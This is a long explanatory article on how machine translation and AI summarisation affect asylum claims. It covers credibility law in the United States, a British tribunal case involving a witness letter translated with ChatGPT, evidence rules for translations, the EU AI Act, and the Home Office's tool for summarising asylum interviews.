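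An officer who followed this guidance could therefore have excused the "we". But the man in the example knew who had written the false statement, while the Afghan woman could not have known that the software had changed a pronoun. Her denial would have sounded like a second contradiction to a sceptical listener. An immigration judge would have heard the same denial and is not bound by a USCIS training module.

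### How small an inconsistency can be

American law gives decision-makers broad discretion to act on a mismatch like this. Under the U.S. Code's *Aliens and Nationality*, they may base a credibility finding on the consistency between an applicant's written and oral statements, "whenever made and whether or not under oath". An inconsistency can count against the applicant "without regard to whether" it "goes to the heart of the applicant's claim". She is not presumed truthful, but according to the text on OMB.report, she gets a rebuttable presumption of credibility on appeal if the judge never explicitly found her not credible.

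Congress introduced this rule in the REAL ID Act of 2005. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains that before then, a judge could disbelieve an applicant because of inconsistencies only if they went to the heart of the claim. The new rule covers every application filed since 11 May 2005.

Small discrepancies can be enough to discredit an asylum seeker. The Eleventh Circuit (2023) describes a man named Serra who said that Cuban police had beaten him. His application listed ten countries he had crossed on his way to the United States, but he later testified to "about 11 or 12". It was also unclear whether he had passed a kidney stone on the day of the beating or several days later. The immigration judge disbelieved him, and the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, upheld that finding based on these two points.

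But the same statute requires judges to consider all the circumstances, including those in which the applicant made each statement, and a lawyer can argue that a machine translation is one of them. Federal courts have also refused to let judges rely on trivial inconsistencies. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, overturned two findings based on them in the summer of 2026.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Perez-Ramos v. Blanche* (2026), a Guatemalan mother who speaks only Mam, a Mayan language, had written that attackers poured boiling water on her son's "leg". At the hearing, one interpreter worked between Mam and Spanish and another between Spanish and English, and the word was "foot". The Board counted this against her, although photographs and a clinical report showed a burn on the lower leg. It also objected that she had written that the men threatened to kill her and her son,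 but testified that they threatened only her, a difference similar to that between "we" and "I". The court called the inconsistencies trivial and said a mistranslation might explain the single-word difference. It ordered the Board to treat her testimony as credible.

That decision sets no precedent, but a similar one five weeks later does. Law.co's *Mbueno-Vita v. Blanche* (2026) reproduces the court's opinion. An Angolan opposition supporter had reported a "foot injury" on his form, then testified that a policeman had hit his right leg, including the ankle, and later mentioned the knee. The judge thought these accounts could not all be true. The transcript shows that the questioning had gone badly. When the man tried to describe the back of a soldier's gun, the government's lawyer asked whether he meant a bow and arrow. The court held that the differences were trivial and that the poor interpretation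 made them even less useful as a test of his honesty.

Relay interpreting, as in the Guatemalan case, is probably not rare. Becker (2026) cites reports that between 10% and 44% of recent arrivals at the Mexican border speak Indigenous languages. The range is so wide that it is mostly evidence of poor counting.

These rulings would only partly help the Afghan woman. Whether she was alone matters more than which part of a leg was hurt, because companions could have been witnesses and a judge may fairly ask why none of them has given a statement. She would also lack the kind of confused exchanges that the applicants in both Ninth Circuit cases could point to, and would need someone like Mirkhail to compare the Pashto with the English.

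### Months, military ranks and "mi jefe"

Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported further errors in September 2023, including names that software had translated as months of the year. It gave the most detail about a Brazilian man it called Carlos, who spent six months in immigration detention in California. He is illiterate and speaks Portuguese. To fill in his asylum papers, he spoke into a tablet, and an app translated what he said.

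His translator, Samara Zuza, said that the form had the wrong names for his city and state and that the sentences were reversed. She thought his first attempts to get out of detention had failed because of these mistakes. He left detention in May 2020, after they began working together, and in 2023 he was living in Massachusetts and applying for residency. It is clear in this case that the applicant used the software himself, because he had nobody to help him.

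Because he can't read, Carlos could not even check the Portuguese text that the software made from his speech.

Respond Crisis Translation reported the "mi jefe" error. A survivor of domestic violence used the phrase for her father, as many Spanish speakers do in casual speech, and AI translated it literally as "my boss". Her first application failed. An officer reading the translation would have pictured violence at work and had no reason to ask about her family.

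Muhammed Yaseen, also at Respond, told Deck that the tools he had tried could not translate some military ranks, or some words for relatives in Dari dialects. Afghan soldiers who fought alongside American forces may need to prove exactly what they did, so an incorrect rank could damage a strong claim, though nobody has reported a claim that failed for this reason.

Nearly all of these reports come from one organisation, Respond. Mirkhail, Yaseen and Zuza all work with it, and its policy director told PBS that the group had received reports of mistranslated Haitian Creole in CBP One, an app then in use at the border. Respond does not use machine translation and campaigns against it, so it has a reason to publicise failures. Its people are also among the few who read both the original and the English in large numbers of asylum files, and by 2023 the group had translated more than 13,000 applications.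 Its founder, Ariel Koren, used to work for Google Translate.

This shows that serious errors have occurred, but not how often. The most quoted figure, 40%, apparently began as a prediction about a hypothetical policy and was later repeated as a description of real cases. Yaseen told Rest of World that if "we rely on machines", he would expect at least 40% of decisions on refugees' applications to be wrong. Five months later, Context reported Koren's account of a translator who estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. Either way, the figure is one translator's guess, and tests on known texts are a better guide to error rates.

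Some support comes from outside the group. Multilingual Connections, a translation company near Chicago that uses machine translation, ran extracts from police interviews through it and told Context that much of the output was nonsense. The Refugee Translation Project in New York refuses to use such tools for its Afghan clients, mainly because personal statements are full of idioms and regional expressions. Google told Context that it rigorously tests each of the 133 languages it then supported. All this was in 2023. The best models have improved greatly since, but an applicant with an old tablet may not be using one.

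Other catalogues and articles add less evidence than one might expect from their number. OECD's *AI Translation Errors Jeopardize US Asylum Cases* (2023) classifies the Context story as an AI incident that led to rejected or delayed applications, although Zuza had blamed the errors only for keeping Carlos in detention. Browning (2026), in a law review article, lists faulty translations among the AI errors that affect asylum claims, along with lawyers' citations of nonexistent cases.

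### What American agencies use

The clearest evidence that officials use machine translation concerns social media. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica found that USCIS had told officers to use Google Translate when vetting applicants' accounts. Deck described the applicants as seeking asylum, while Context described them as seeking refugee status, which people normally apply for from abroad. Either way, a mistranslated post could do the same damage as a mistranslated affidavit, because the law lets officers compare an applicant's story with any other evidence in the file.

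Border officials have their own app, CBP Translate, which uses Google's translation service, according to *Machine Translation at the Border*. Federal immigration agencies also have contracts with LanguageLine, TransPerfect and Lionbridge, some worth millions of dollars. All three companies advertise machine translation but also supply human linguists, so a contract does not prove that software translated anyone's testimony. Deck found that each agency decides for itself whether to use the automated service.

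Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington think tank, told Context that it was unclear how much machine translation was used in immigration cases because the agencies disclosed so little. The Department of Justice and Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not answer Context's questions. None of these reports documents an agency using software to translate an applicant's statement for the official deciding the claim. The two failures described in most detail, in the cases of the Afghan woman and Carlos, involve papers that applicants submitted.

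### Who supplies the interpreter

People who apply to USCIS for asylum must bring their own interpreter to the interview unless they can manage in English. During the pandemic, USCIS's *Asylum Interview Interpreter Requirement Modification Due to COVID–19* (2020) temporarily changed this rule, and from 23 September 2020 applicants ordinarily had to use a government-provided telephone interpreter. USCIS extended the change several times before its *Affirmative Asylum Applicants Must Provide Interpreters Starting Sept. 13* (2023) announced a return to the old rule. Settle In's *Interpretation Requirements for Affirmative Asylum Applicants*, a page for newcomers updated in March 2026, still gives that rule and warns that coming without a qualified interpreter can delay a claim or get it denied.

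The government's telephone interpreters seem to have been an improvement. In Fronteras Desk's *Asylum seekers must again bring their own interpreter to USCIS interviews*, the Phoenix lawyer Ray Ybarra Maldonado recalled applicants bringing friends who had no idea how to interpret, and said interviews went more smoothly by telephone. In immigration court, by contrast, the government pays for interpretation, as Wright notes in a University of Chicago thesis. An applicant may therefore rely on a translation app for the form, a friend for the interview and a professional interpreter for the hearing, before a judge compares the three versions of the story.

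MultiLingual's *United States Citizenship and Immigration Agency Ends Free Interpreter Services* (2025) reported that USCIS had announced on Facebook that it would stop providing interpreters for field-office appointments from 28 September 2025. Ahluwalia Law's *USCIS Clarifies Interpreter Requirements for Field Office Interviews* describes the announcement as a reminder of existing policy, with no formal amendment to the agency's manual. The two also disagree about whether a friend or relative may interpret. According to MyAttorneyUSA, however, the field-office policy, which dates from 2017, expressly excludes asylum interviews and credible fear screenings. The announcement did not change the position of asylum applicants, who already had to bring an interpreter.

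A more important change took effect on 28 July 2026, when USCIS's *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (2026) began allowing officers to send an application to immigration court on the written record alone. USCIS still has to interview someone before it grants or denies asylum. It estimates that the rule could affect up to 444,724 of its 1,434,145 pending cases, and about 132,000 new ones a year. These figures exclude claims that officers consider too weak on their merits. USCIS expects to refer few people whom it would otherwise have granted asylum, and officers can still offer any applicant an interview.

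The English text of the application matters more when the applicant is not interviewed. Applicants generally have to file within a year of arriving in the United States, and missing that deadline is one of the grounds for referral without an interview. If software changes an arrival date from March to May, or the reverse, an officer may misjudge whether the applicant met the deadline, without ever meeting the applicant, who could have corrected the mistake. An officer who reads "my boss" instead of "my father" may conclude that the claim has no legal basis.

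Skipping the interview also removes one opportunity for contradictions, particularly if an untrained friend would have interpreted. A judge considers a referred claim afresh with an interpreter in the room, so a referral is not a refusal. But the first person to question the applicant about her form may then be a government lawyer arguing against her, possibly years after she signed it.

USCIS has also dropped the requirement that its referral letters assess the applicant's credibility. It argues that officers waste time writing such assessments when they are referring a case for another reason. Until now, a letter that mentioned an inconsistency gave the applicant's lawyer a reason to have the original statement checked before the hearing.

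## A ChatGPT-translated witness letter before a British asylum tribunal

In *AA v SOSHD*, a British asylum appeal decided on 5 October 2026, the judge learned by asking the witness who had put the letter through translation software and which program it was. Nobody has reported either fact about the Afghan woman's statement. The appellant, AA, whose name the tribunal withheld, said he belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that Egypt banned in 2013. The Home Office had refused to protect him, and he appealed to the Immigration and Asylum Chamber of the First-tier Tribunal. SOSHD stands for the Secretary of State for the Home Department.

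A witness known as YR, who had taken part in political activities with AA in Egypt, wrote a letter certifying that AA belonged to the party and calling him one of its distinguished members. AA's standing in the movement mattered. According to the British government's *Country policy and information note* (2026) on Egypt, claimants have to demonstrate that they are at risk, and the risk to an opponent of the state depends partly on the person's role and activities.

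### The sentence at the end of the letter

*AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026), an article by a barrister who writes about AI in the courts, quotes what Judge C.J. Williams wrote about the letter. The judge began by asking YR how he had produced it. YR answered that he had written it with someone's help and that his daughter had then translated it into English.

But the letter's last sentence was an offer to adapt the text into a formal affidavit, add notarization language or use "more neutral wording", ending with "let me know and I can adjust it". The judge recognised this as a typical chatbot prompt for further instructions, and asked YR whether he had used ChatGPT or something similar to draft the letter. YR said he had written it himself in Arabic and used ChatGPT to translate it. His daughter had then compared the two versions to make sure the meaning was the same.

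YR first said that the daughter had translated the letter, then that she had checked the translation. The change may be innocent, since people who paste text into a chatbot and look over the result may well say that they translated it. A less charitable judge might have concluded that YR admitted to using ChatGPT only because he had been found out. In the passage that Lee quotes, Judge Williams instead criticised AA's solicitors, calling it unfortunate that the tribunal had noticed the sentence when they had not. The judge also regretted that a witness due to give oral evidence had not produced a witness statement with a statement of truth.

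The leftover sentence also casts doubt on the daughter's check. It had no counterpart in the Arabic, so a line-by-line comparison would have revealed it. Perhaps she read only for the general meaning, or perhaps someone later copied more of ChatGPT's answer into the letter than she had seen. This addition was harmless because it so obviously didn't belong. If ChatGPT had added a date or a second arrest in the same style as the rest of the letter, a quick comparison could easily have missed it.

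The sentence also doesn't establish whether ChatGPT only translated. Chatbots often add such offers to a plain translation, but ChatGPT could also have offered more neutral wording because someone had asked for a persuasive letter. The saved conversation would show what YR typed and what he asked for. The judgment quotes the letter as calling AA "distinguiushed". ChatGPT seldom misspells common English words, so a person may have retyped or edited the translation, or the error may have been made in the judgment.

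Lee sensibly advises lawyers to check documents for stray AI text before filing them. But if a solicitor had merely deleted the sentence, the letter would have looked more trustworthy without being better translated, and the judge might never have known to ask. A solicitor who finds such a sentence would do better to ask the witness how he made the document, and then tell the tribunal.

### What the Home Office argued

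Mr Lack, for the Home Office, did not argue that the AI translation reduced the letter's weight. The judge recorded this with the qualification that there had been "some human involvement". A general objection to AI would have been awkward for the Home Office, which uses two generative AI tools in asylum decisions, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*.

Mr Lack objected that YR's evidence went further than AA's own account of his involvement. The translation matters here because any exaggeration could have come from the witness or from the software. If YR described AA with the Arabic word *ma'ruf*, "well known", then "distinguished" overstates what he wrote. If he wrote *bariz*, "prominent", the English is about right and any exaggeration is his own. Someone who reads Arabic could check this quickly if the original was available.

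The decision is weak authority for anyone who wants to rely on a machine translation. First-tier Tribunal decisions do not bind other courts or other judges of the same tribunal. The tribunal also made no ruling on the use of machine translation, because the Home Office had not raised the issue. The Home Office might well raise it in another case, especially if nobody had compared the translation with the original.

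### Admissibility and weight in a British appeal

Admissibility is whether a court will consider a piece of evidence, and weight is how much the court relies on it. British asylum judges exclude little evidence. The *Consolidated FtT IAC Rules*, which govern their procedure, let them admit evidence that a civil court would not. They regularly admit unsworn letters and second-hand reports, because people who flee a country can rarely collect sworn evidence from it. Judges at the International Criminal Court have similarly broad discretion.

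The main dispute is usually over how much weight to give a document. Under *Tanveer Ahmed*, a 2002 decision that British judges still apply, the claimant has to show that a document is reliable, and the judge considers it together with all the other evidence. The Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-002531* describes the case of another appellant, whose father had allegedly been active in the Muslim Brotherhood. A lawyer had provided papers about the father's prosecution, conviction and sentence. The First-tier judge noted that no witness statement supported them, found the appellant's answers vague, and dismissed the appeal.

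With a translated letter, the judge has to decide whether the witness is telling the truth and whether the English conveys what he wrote. Either problem can occur without the other. AA's case could have raised both, but questioning YR at the hearing could mostly help with judging truthfulness, not the translation.

The chamber's rules require an English translation of any foreign-language document but do not restrict who may translate it. The requirements for witness statements have been stricter. A practice direction of May 2022, quoted in the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association's *Letter Regarding Witness Evidence Requirements in FtTIAC Practice Direction* (2023), required a party to file both the foreign-language statement and its translation. The translator had to sign the original and certify that the translation was accurate. The witness had to state, in his own language, that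 he believed the facts to be true.

A new direction replaced the 2022 practice direction on 1 November 2024, according to Danielle Cohen Immigration Law Solicitors' *New Practice Direction of the Immigration and Asylum Chamber*. The replacement (First-tier Tribunal, 2024) also has a section on witness statements. But the 2022 wording remains a good model for machine translation because it makes the witness responsible for the facts, in words he understands, and another person responsible for the English.

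A statement of truth is a signed declaration that the witness believes the facts in the document. In the civil courts of England and Wales, someone who signs one without an honest belief in the contents can face proceedings for contempt of court. YR answered questions at the hearing, so the judge could hear his evidence without one. But a statement of truth under the Arabic text would have committed him to particular words. His signature under an English text would be worth much less if he could not read it well enough to notice a mistake. It would also be no evidence that the translation was accurate.

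The daughter may have been able to certify the translation herself, since the passages of the 2022 direction that ILPA quoted did not require a professional. In *Certification of Translations* (2024), the main British translation associations, ATC, ITI and CIOL, asked the government to tell people to use a translator or company with a clear affiliation to a recognised professional body. Such a rule would benefit their members, but it would also give a judge some evidence of the translator's competence and make it easier to complain about bad work. A relative will usually translate for free and may know the witness's dialect better than a stranger, but also has a reason to help the witness, so the tribunal should know who the translator is.

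### The solicitors' duty to check

The criticism of AA's solicitors followed a stern warning about AI from a higher court. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* ("UK" is a party's initials), decided earlier in 2026, the Upper Tribunal considered two cases of legal representatives misusing AI. One solicitor had filed an application citing a case that did not exist. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that his "best guess" was that he had accidentally used the AI mode of a Google search.

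The summary by EIN, an immigration law information service, warns that supervisors who fail to check their staff's drafting are likely to be referred to a professional regulator. The tribunal's forms now require a representative to confirm that each cited authority exists, can be found from the citation, and supports the point it is cited for.

Those measures concern legal research, and a wrong citation is much easier to catch than a wrong translation because any lawyer can look up the case. AA's solicitors could have noticed an English sentence that made no sense, but they would have needed an Arabic reader to notice that "well known" had become "distinguished". A similar declaration for translations would still be useful. The solicitor could confirm that the original is in the file, that its passages can be matched with the English, and that a named person who reads both languages has compared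 them.

Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal observes that uploading confidential documents into open source AI tools* reports the tribunal's view, in the same judgment, that putting confidential documents into a tool such as ChatGPT waives client confidentiality and legal privilege. The tribunal called such tools "open source", although ChatGPT is a commercial service and its terms on storing and using text vary between accounts. As a witness, YR did not owe AA a lawyer's duty of confidentiality, but he was sending a company a document that identified a man as a member of a banned movement. A solicitor who had discussed the letter with him beforehand could have suggested a safer way to translate it.

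### Certificates in American immigration courts

American immigration courts also admit hearsay. The Federal Rules of Evidence do not bind their judges, who usually consider whether evidence is probative and its use fundamentally fair. But federal regulations are more specific about translations than the British rules are. A foreign-language document must come with an English translation and a signed certificate in which the translator states that she is competent to translate it and that the translation is true and accurate to the best of her abilities. For documents sent to USCIS, the translator must certify that the translation is complete as well as accurate.

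Neither regulation requires a professional qualification, so YR's daughter could have signed the certificate if she was competent. ChatGPT could not, because a person has to vouch for the translation. The person who pasted in the text cannot honestly sign either unless he reads both languages. A bilingual person who has compared every sentence and corrected the output has a much better claim to be the translator, though the regulations were not written with post-editing in mind. That person should say on the certificate that they started from a machine translation.

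As another safeguard, the immigration courts' practice manual covers witnesses who sign a statement in English without understanding English. An interpreter must certify that someone read the statement to the witness in a language he understands, and that he understood it before signing. This might have saved the Afghan woman's claim, because she would have heard "we" where she had written "I" if someone had read the statement back to her in Pashto.

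Reading back works only if the interpreter translates from the English text. An interpreter who has the original may read that out instead, and the witness will then confirm her own words. Reading back also depends on the listener's attention. In the Finnish interview, the mistaken blow to the face went uncorrected during the reading. Comparing the texts side by side is better for long statements, and a careful lawyer would do both when a refusal could depend on one word.

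### The interpreter as a conduit

In American criminal trials, a translated statement can face a hearsay objection, which rarely matters in an asylum hearing. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that it is true. Suppose a suspect speaks Creole to an officer through an interpreter, and the officer later tells the jury what the suspect said. The officer's testimony may be hearsay because he understood only the interpreter's English, and the interpreter who chose those words is absent.

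Many courts avoid the difficulty by treating the interpreter as a conduit, so that the English counts as the suspect's own statement. In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), the Ninth Circuit listed four considerations for deciding whether to do so:

1. which side supplied the interpreter;
2. whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead or distort;
3. the interpreter's qualifications and language skill;
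4. whether people's later actions fitted the conversation as translated.

The Eleventh Circuit took another view in *United States v. Charles* (2013). A Haitian woman had answered a border officer's questions through a telephone interpreter, and the officer repeated the interpreter's English at her trial. The court held that the English words were the interpreter's own statements, so she had a constitutional right to cross-examine the interpreter. It upheld her conviction anyway, because her lawyer had not objected and the law had not been clear enough for the mistake to count as plain error.

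*Charles* is more realistic about translation, because an interpreter who chooses between "rape" and "sleep with", as those in the Akayesu trial had to, makes decisions that a lawyer may want to ask about. The conduit doctrine is more practical, since having to track down every interpreter would make many cases impossible to try. Under *Nazemian*, a court can still refuse to apply the doctrine to an incompetent interpreter.

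Software fits neither approach well. It has no personal motive to mislead, and the fourth consideration applies much as before. The third is harder to apply, because a program has no formal qualifications and its skill varies by language, version and type of text. *Charles* would seem to give the defendant a right to question whoever chose the words, but no person chose them. An engineer from the company could explain how the model works in general but probably wouldn't know why it wrote "distinguished".

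A machine translation might get past the hearsay rule more easily than a human one. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker and coordinates generated by Google Earth were not hearsay, because a machine had produced them and only a person can make an assertion in the legal sense. The court treated concerns about malfunction as a matter for the authentication rules, which can require a party to show that a process gives accurate results. But a translation, unlike the coordinates, conveys a person's assertion, and far fewer people can check it than can check a location with a GPS receiver.

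The proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would address part of this gap. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert, and that evidence would have to meet the standard for expert testimony if a witness gave it. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. On the ordinary timetable, the rule could take effect on 1 December 2027 at the earliest.

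The rule would probably apply to an unchecked machine translation, since translating testimony takes expertise. Lawyers would then have a reason to hire a translator, who could check the text, adopt it as her own and answer questions about it. That would usually be simpler than proving that a particular version of ChatGPT is reliable for Egyptian Arabic. Immigration courts would not have to apply the rule, but their judges could ask the same questions when deciding how much weight to give a translation.

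### Google Translate at the roadside

Courts have ruled on machine translation mainly in cases about police searches. The Professional Interpreter's blog post *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) describes two. In 2017 a Kansas trooper used Google Translate to ask Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke little English, for permission to search his car. The Spanish on the screen used *buscar*, which normally means to look for something, and when translated back by the same program, the sentence became "Can I find the car?" Cruz-Zamora agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. After interpreters examined the exchange, a federal court held in 2018 that the consent was not clear enough and excluded the drugs from evidence.

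In the other case, a Pennsylvania trooper passed a phone back and forth with Vismani Canales Carmenates, a Spanish speaker. The app left some long answers untranslated and translated part of another as "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle but didn't use them. In December 2021, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of the evidence.

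These programs are old, and current models would probably translate the Kansas question correctly. The cases also concerned whether a suspect had understood a question, while an asylum tribunal wants to know what a witness said. But the cases show how a court can examine a translation when there is no human translator to cross-examine. The Kansas court had the Spanish wording and people who could explain what was wrong with it.

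Translating a text back into its original language, as someone did with the Kansas question, is a simple first test that even a lawyer with no Spanish can run. It can mislead, though, because the second translation may hide an error in the first or add a new one. Running the original program again cannot replace a human check either, because an LLM may give a different answer each time and the company may have withdrawn the version that the witness used.

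Automatically excluding a translation that no qualified person can vouch for would be harsh on an asylum seeker with no money and a single supporting letter. The judge can admit the translation, rely on it for the general point, and give little weight to any particular word. If the witness is present, the hearing interpreter can put the important sentences to him. If he is in Cairo and cannot be reached, the best remedy is a professional translation of the disputed lines. The party that wants to rely on the exact wording should have to get one, including the Home Office when it uses a discrepancy to attack a claim.

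### What a careful filing would contain

YR's letter could have reached the judge in much better condition for very little money. The solicitors would have filed his signed Arabic text with a statement of truth in Arabic, and put the English beside it with numbered paragraphs. They would also have kept ChatGPT's unedited answer and the instruction that produced it, in case anyone asked whether it had translated the letter or written it. A short certificate from the daughter would have covered most of the rest. This one is invented, including the corrections:

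> I am YR's daughter. I read Arabic and English well but am not a professional translator. On 4 August 2026 my father used ChatGPT [model and version] to translate his signed letter, with the instruction "Translate this into English." On 5 August I compared every sentence with the Arabic. In paragraph 3, I changed "distinguished" to "well known", which is closer to *ma'ruf*. I deleted a final sentence that was not in the Arabic. I left nothing else out and added nothing. I believe the English text is accurate and complete, and I am willing to answer questions about it.

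With this in the file, the Home Office could still say that the daughter was biased or the translation was wrong. But its representative could send paragraph 3 to an Arabic translator before the hearing, and the judge could call the daughter to explain the change.

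## AI in the asylum interview: EU rules and the Home Office summaries

Witnesses like YR can use whatever software they like, but as of late 2026 there is no public evidence that any asylum authority uses software to interpret the substantive interview, in which an official asks the applicant why she fled. Dutch and British officials have made it fairly clear that they don't. For most other countries there is no evidence either way, and asylum agencies publish so little about their tools that a small trial could easily go unnoticed.

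The Netherlands has brought translation software closest to the asylum interview. Under the procedure that took effect on 12 June 2026, applicants fill in questionnaires on a tablet in their own language, and software translates the answers for the immigration service, the IND. According to the IND's *Frequently asked questions for interpreters and translators* (2026), there is no longer a separate application interview, and normally no interpreter is present while applicants fill in the forms. An interpreter still works at the substantive interview, in person where possible. If anyone doubts a translated answer, the IND can telephone an interpreter, who makes the final judgement.

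Somebody has to doubt the translation before it is checked, and a mistake that reads fluently will often go unnoticed until the interview, when the applicant seems to contradict her own form. The IND stores the original answers, so an interpreter can then quickly establish whether the applicant or the software changed the story. The Afghan woman whose "I" became "we" got that check only after a judge had refused her claim.

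Other European authorities use software for work less closely tied to the asylum interview. Austria's asylum authority has reported using DeepL, a translation program, for information about countries of origin. Verfassungsblog's *Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (2025) reports that, according to aid groups, Austrian border guards and the EU border agency Frontex use translation tools to talk to people on the move. France has a three-year grant of €21 million for translating asylum interviews and testing AI. EUAA's *AMIF fund for new technologies in interpretation services* lists these as separate components, which suggests that human interpreters translate the interviews, though it does not say so. The AI may help with documentary research but not with drafting decisions.

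German officials use software to analyse asylum applicants' accents, not to translate what they say. Vallorani (2026) explains in *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* that the applicant describes a picture in her native language over the telephone, and the program compares her accent with stored voices to estimate where she comes from. The German authorities have acknowledged a 15% margin of error.

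Alex Norris, Britain's asylum minister at the time, told Parliament in November 2025 that the Home Office did not use AI for interpreting or translation but was exploring what the technology could do (Norris, 2025, *Asylum*). In April 2026, he said that the Home Office did not use AI to transcribe asylum interviews either (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

Much of the risk therefore lies in the encounters around the interview, where an interpreter may not have been booked. *Between humans and machines* (Torvatn, 2026), a Norwegian report on public services, recommends monitoring such "grey zones" and developing quality standards for interpreting tools.

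### The right to an interpreter and a recording

The EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation sets the rules for interviews in nearly all member states. It has applied since 12 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1348* (2024). The authority must provide an interpreter "who is able to ensure appropriate communication" for the personal interview, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Asylum Procedure Regulation*.

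Verfassungsblog reads this as a right to a human interpreter. That is the natural reading, although the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (2024) does not define "interpreter". It lets applicants ask for an interpreter of a particular sex, which would make little sense if the interpreter were a program. A government that wanted to replace interpreters with software would have to argue that "interpreter" includes a machine and that the machine ensures appropriate communication in a language such as Tigrinya.

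The rules are looser outside the interview. When someone registers or lodges an application, the authority must provide a publicly funded interpreter only if the two sides can't communicate properly without one. This would allow the Dutch tablets if they make proper communication possible. The authority must also have relevant documents translated when it needs them to examine the claim, and the Regulation doesn't forbid using software for this.

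The best protection against a bad translation may be the rule on recording the interview. The authority must make an audio recording and put a report or transcript in the file. The applicant must have a chance to point out mistranslations and other factual mistakes, either at the end of the interview or within a time limit before the decision, with an interpreter's help if necessary. She and her lawyer must also get the report or transcript in good time before the decision. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (2025) restates this last requirement in correcting the wording.

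EUAA's *Practical Guide on the Audio Recording of Personal Interviews* (2025) advises authorities on how to record interviews and train staff to do so. The IND plans to keep the recordings for ten years and to let the applicant's representative and the courts listen to them. These access rights cover the report, the transcript and the recording. If an official uses software to summarise the transcript, the recording rules do not clearly entitle the applicant to see the summary.

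### Translation under the AI Act

The EU's other relevant law is the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which sets its strictest requirements, short of a ban, for "high-risk" systems. Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes helping public authorities examine asylum applications and assess how reliable the evidence is. Companies that supply such systems must manage the risks, test for accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible.

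Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The system must also do one of four kinds of limited task, such as preparatory work for an assessment. The Act's preamble gives the translation of "initial documents" as an example of preparatory work. A system that profiles individuals does not qualify for the exemption.

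The preamble doesn't explain which documents are initial. A birth certificate would seem to qualify, and a registration form might too. Testimony is much harder to fit into the exemption, because the preamble's reason for the exemption is that preparatory tools have very little effect on the later assessment. If an official compares an applicant's statements word by word, the translation can decide the case.

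A software company could argue instead that a general translation program is not intended for examining asylum claims, so it is not on the list. That is plausible for a program sold to everybody, but less plausible for an authority that builds the program into its asylum procedure, because the Act can treat an organisation that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose as the supplier, with all the supplier's duties. No court has settled this, since the duties do not yet apply.

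The EU AI Act's rules for systems listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that delayed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force only six days before that date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027.

The delay may matter less than it appears to. Johari (2026) argues that the ban on sending people back to persecution already imposes procedural requirements on any asylum authority that uses AI to construct the factual record, and that the delay does not suspend them. The legal argument is sound, but it mostly helps applicants who are challenging a decision and know that software was involved. The AI Act, by contrast, would require someone to test the system before it was used in their cases.

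### From transcript to summary in Britain

Neither EU law binds the Home Office, which since 27 April 2026 has used a large language model on the records of asylum interviews. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the English transcript of an interview for the official who will decide the claim. The tool doesn't translate, and a human has usually interpreted the interview. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions about country policy.

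A summary can make an interpreter's mistake worse. Suppose an applicant says that soldiers shot her brother, and the interpreter says "cousin". Twenty questions later she mentions her dead brother, the official asks what happened to the cousin, and she replies that she never mentioned one. An official who reads the transcript may well suspect that the interpreter made a mistake. A summary could instead list two dead relatives, or state that she was inconsistent about who died.

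American judges have used confused exchanges like this one to detect bad interpreting, but a summary is meant to remove that sort of clutter. Even a faithful summary will repeat "cousin" if the transcript contains no sign of the interpreter's error.

### The pilot

The Home Office tried the tool in two eight-week phases in 2024. Sixty officials used it in the first phase and 45 in the second, with 15 others working without it each time. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The figure is only a rough guide because the officials logged their own cases, 334 with the tool and 95 without, and the two participating units were chosen for their availability.

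Technical specialists read every summary before an official could use it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information. Only 26 users answered a survey after the first phase, and 23% of them (about six officials) said they were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. Some users also complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript their information came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

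The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample from both groups, and about the same proportion met the standard. They attributed none of the faulty decisions to the tool. This is mildly reassuring, but the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be bad, so the pilot couldn't show what officials do when they receive one, which is the more important question now that the tool is in general use.

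### What "failed" means

After the rollout, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports from freedom of information answers that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 without a stated result. Summaries that failed or that a reviewer flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

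A summary fails if the reviewers judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. The form has three other criteria, none of which can fail a summary by itself. One is relevance, which covers whether the summary omits the most important facts from the interview. Illingworth rightly objects that a low relevance score isn't enough to fail a summary, since an omitted fact is the hardest kind of error for a busy official to notice. A reviewer could still fail a summary with a large gap by judging it "not useful", but the rule doesn't require this.

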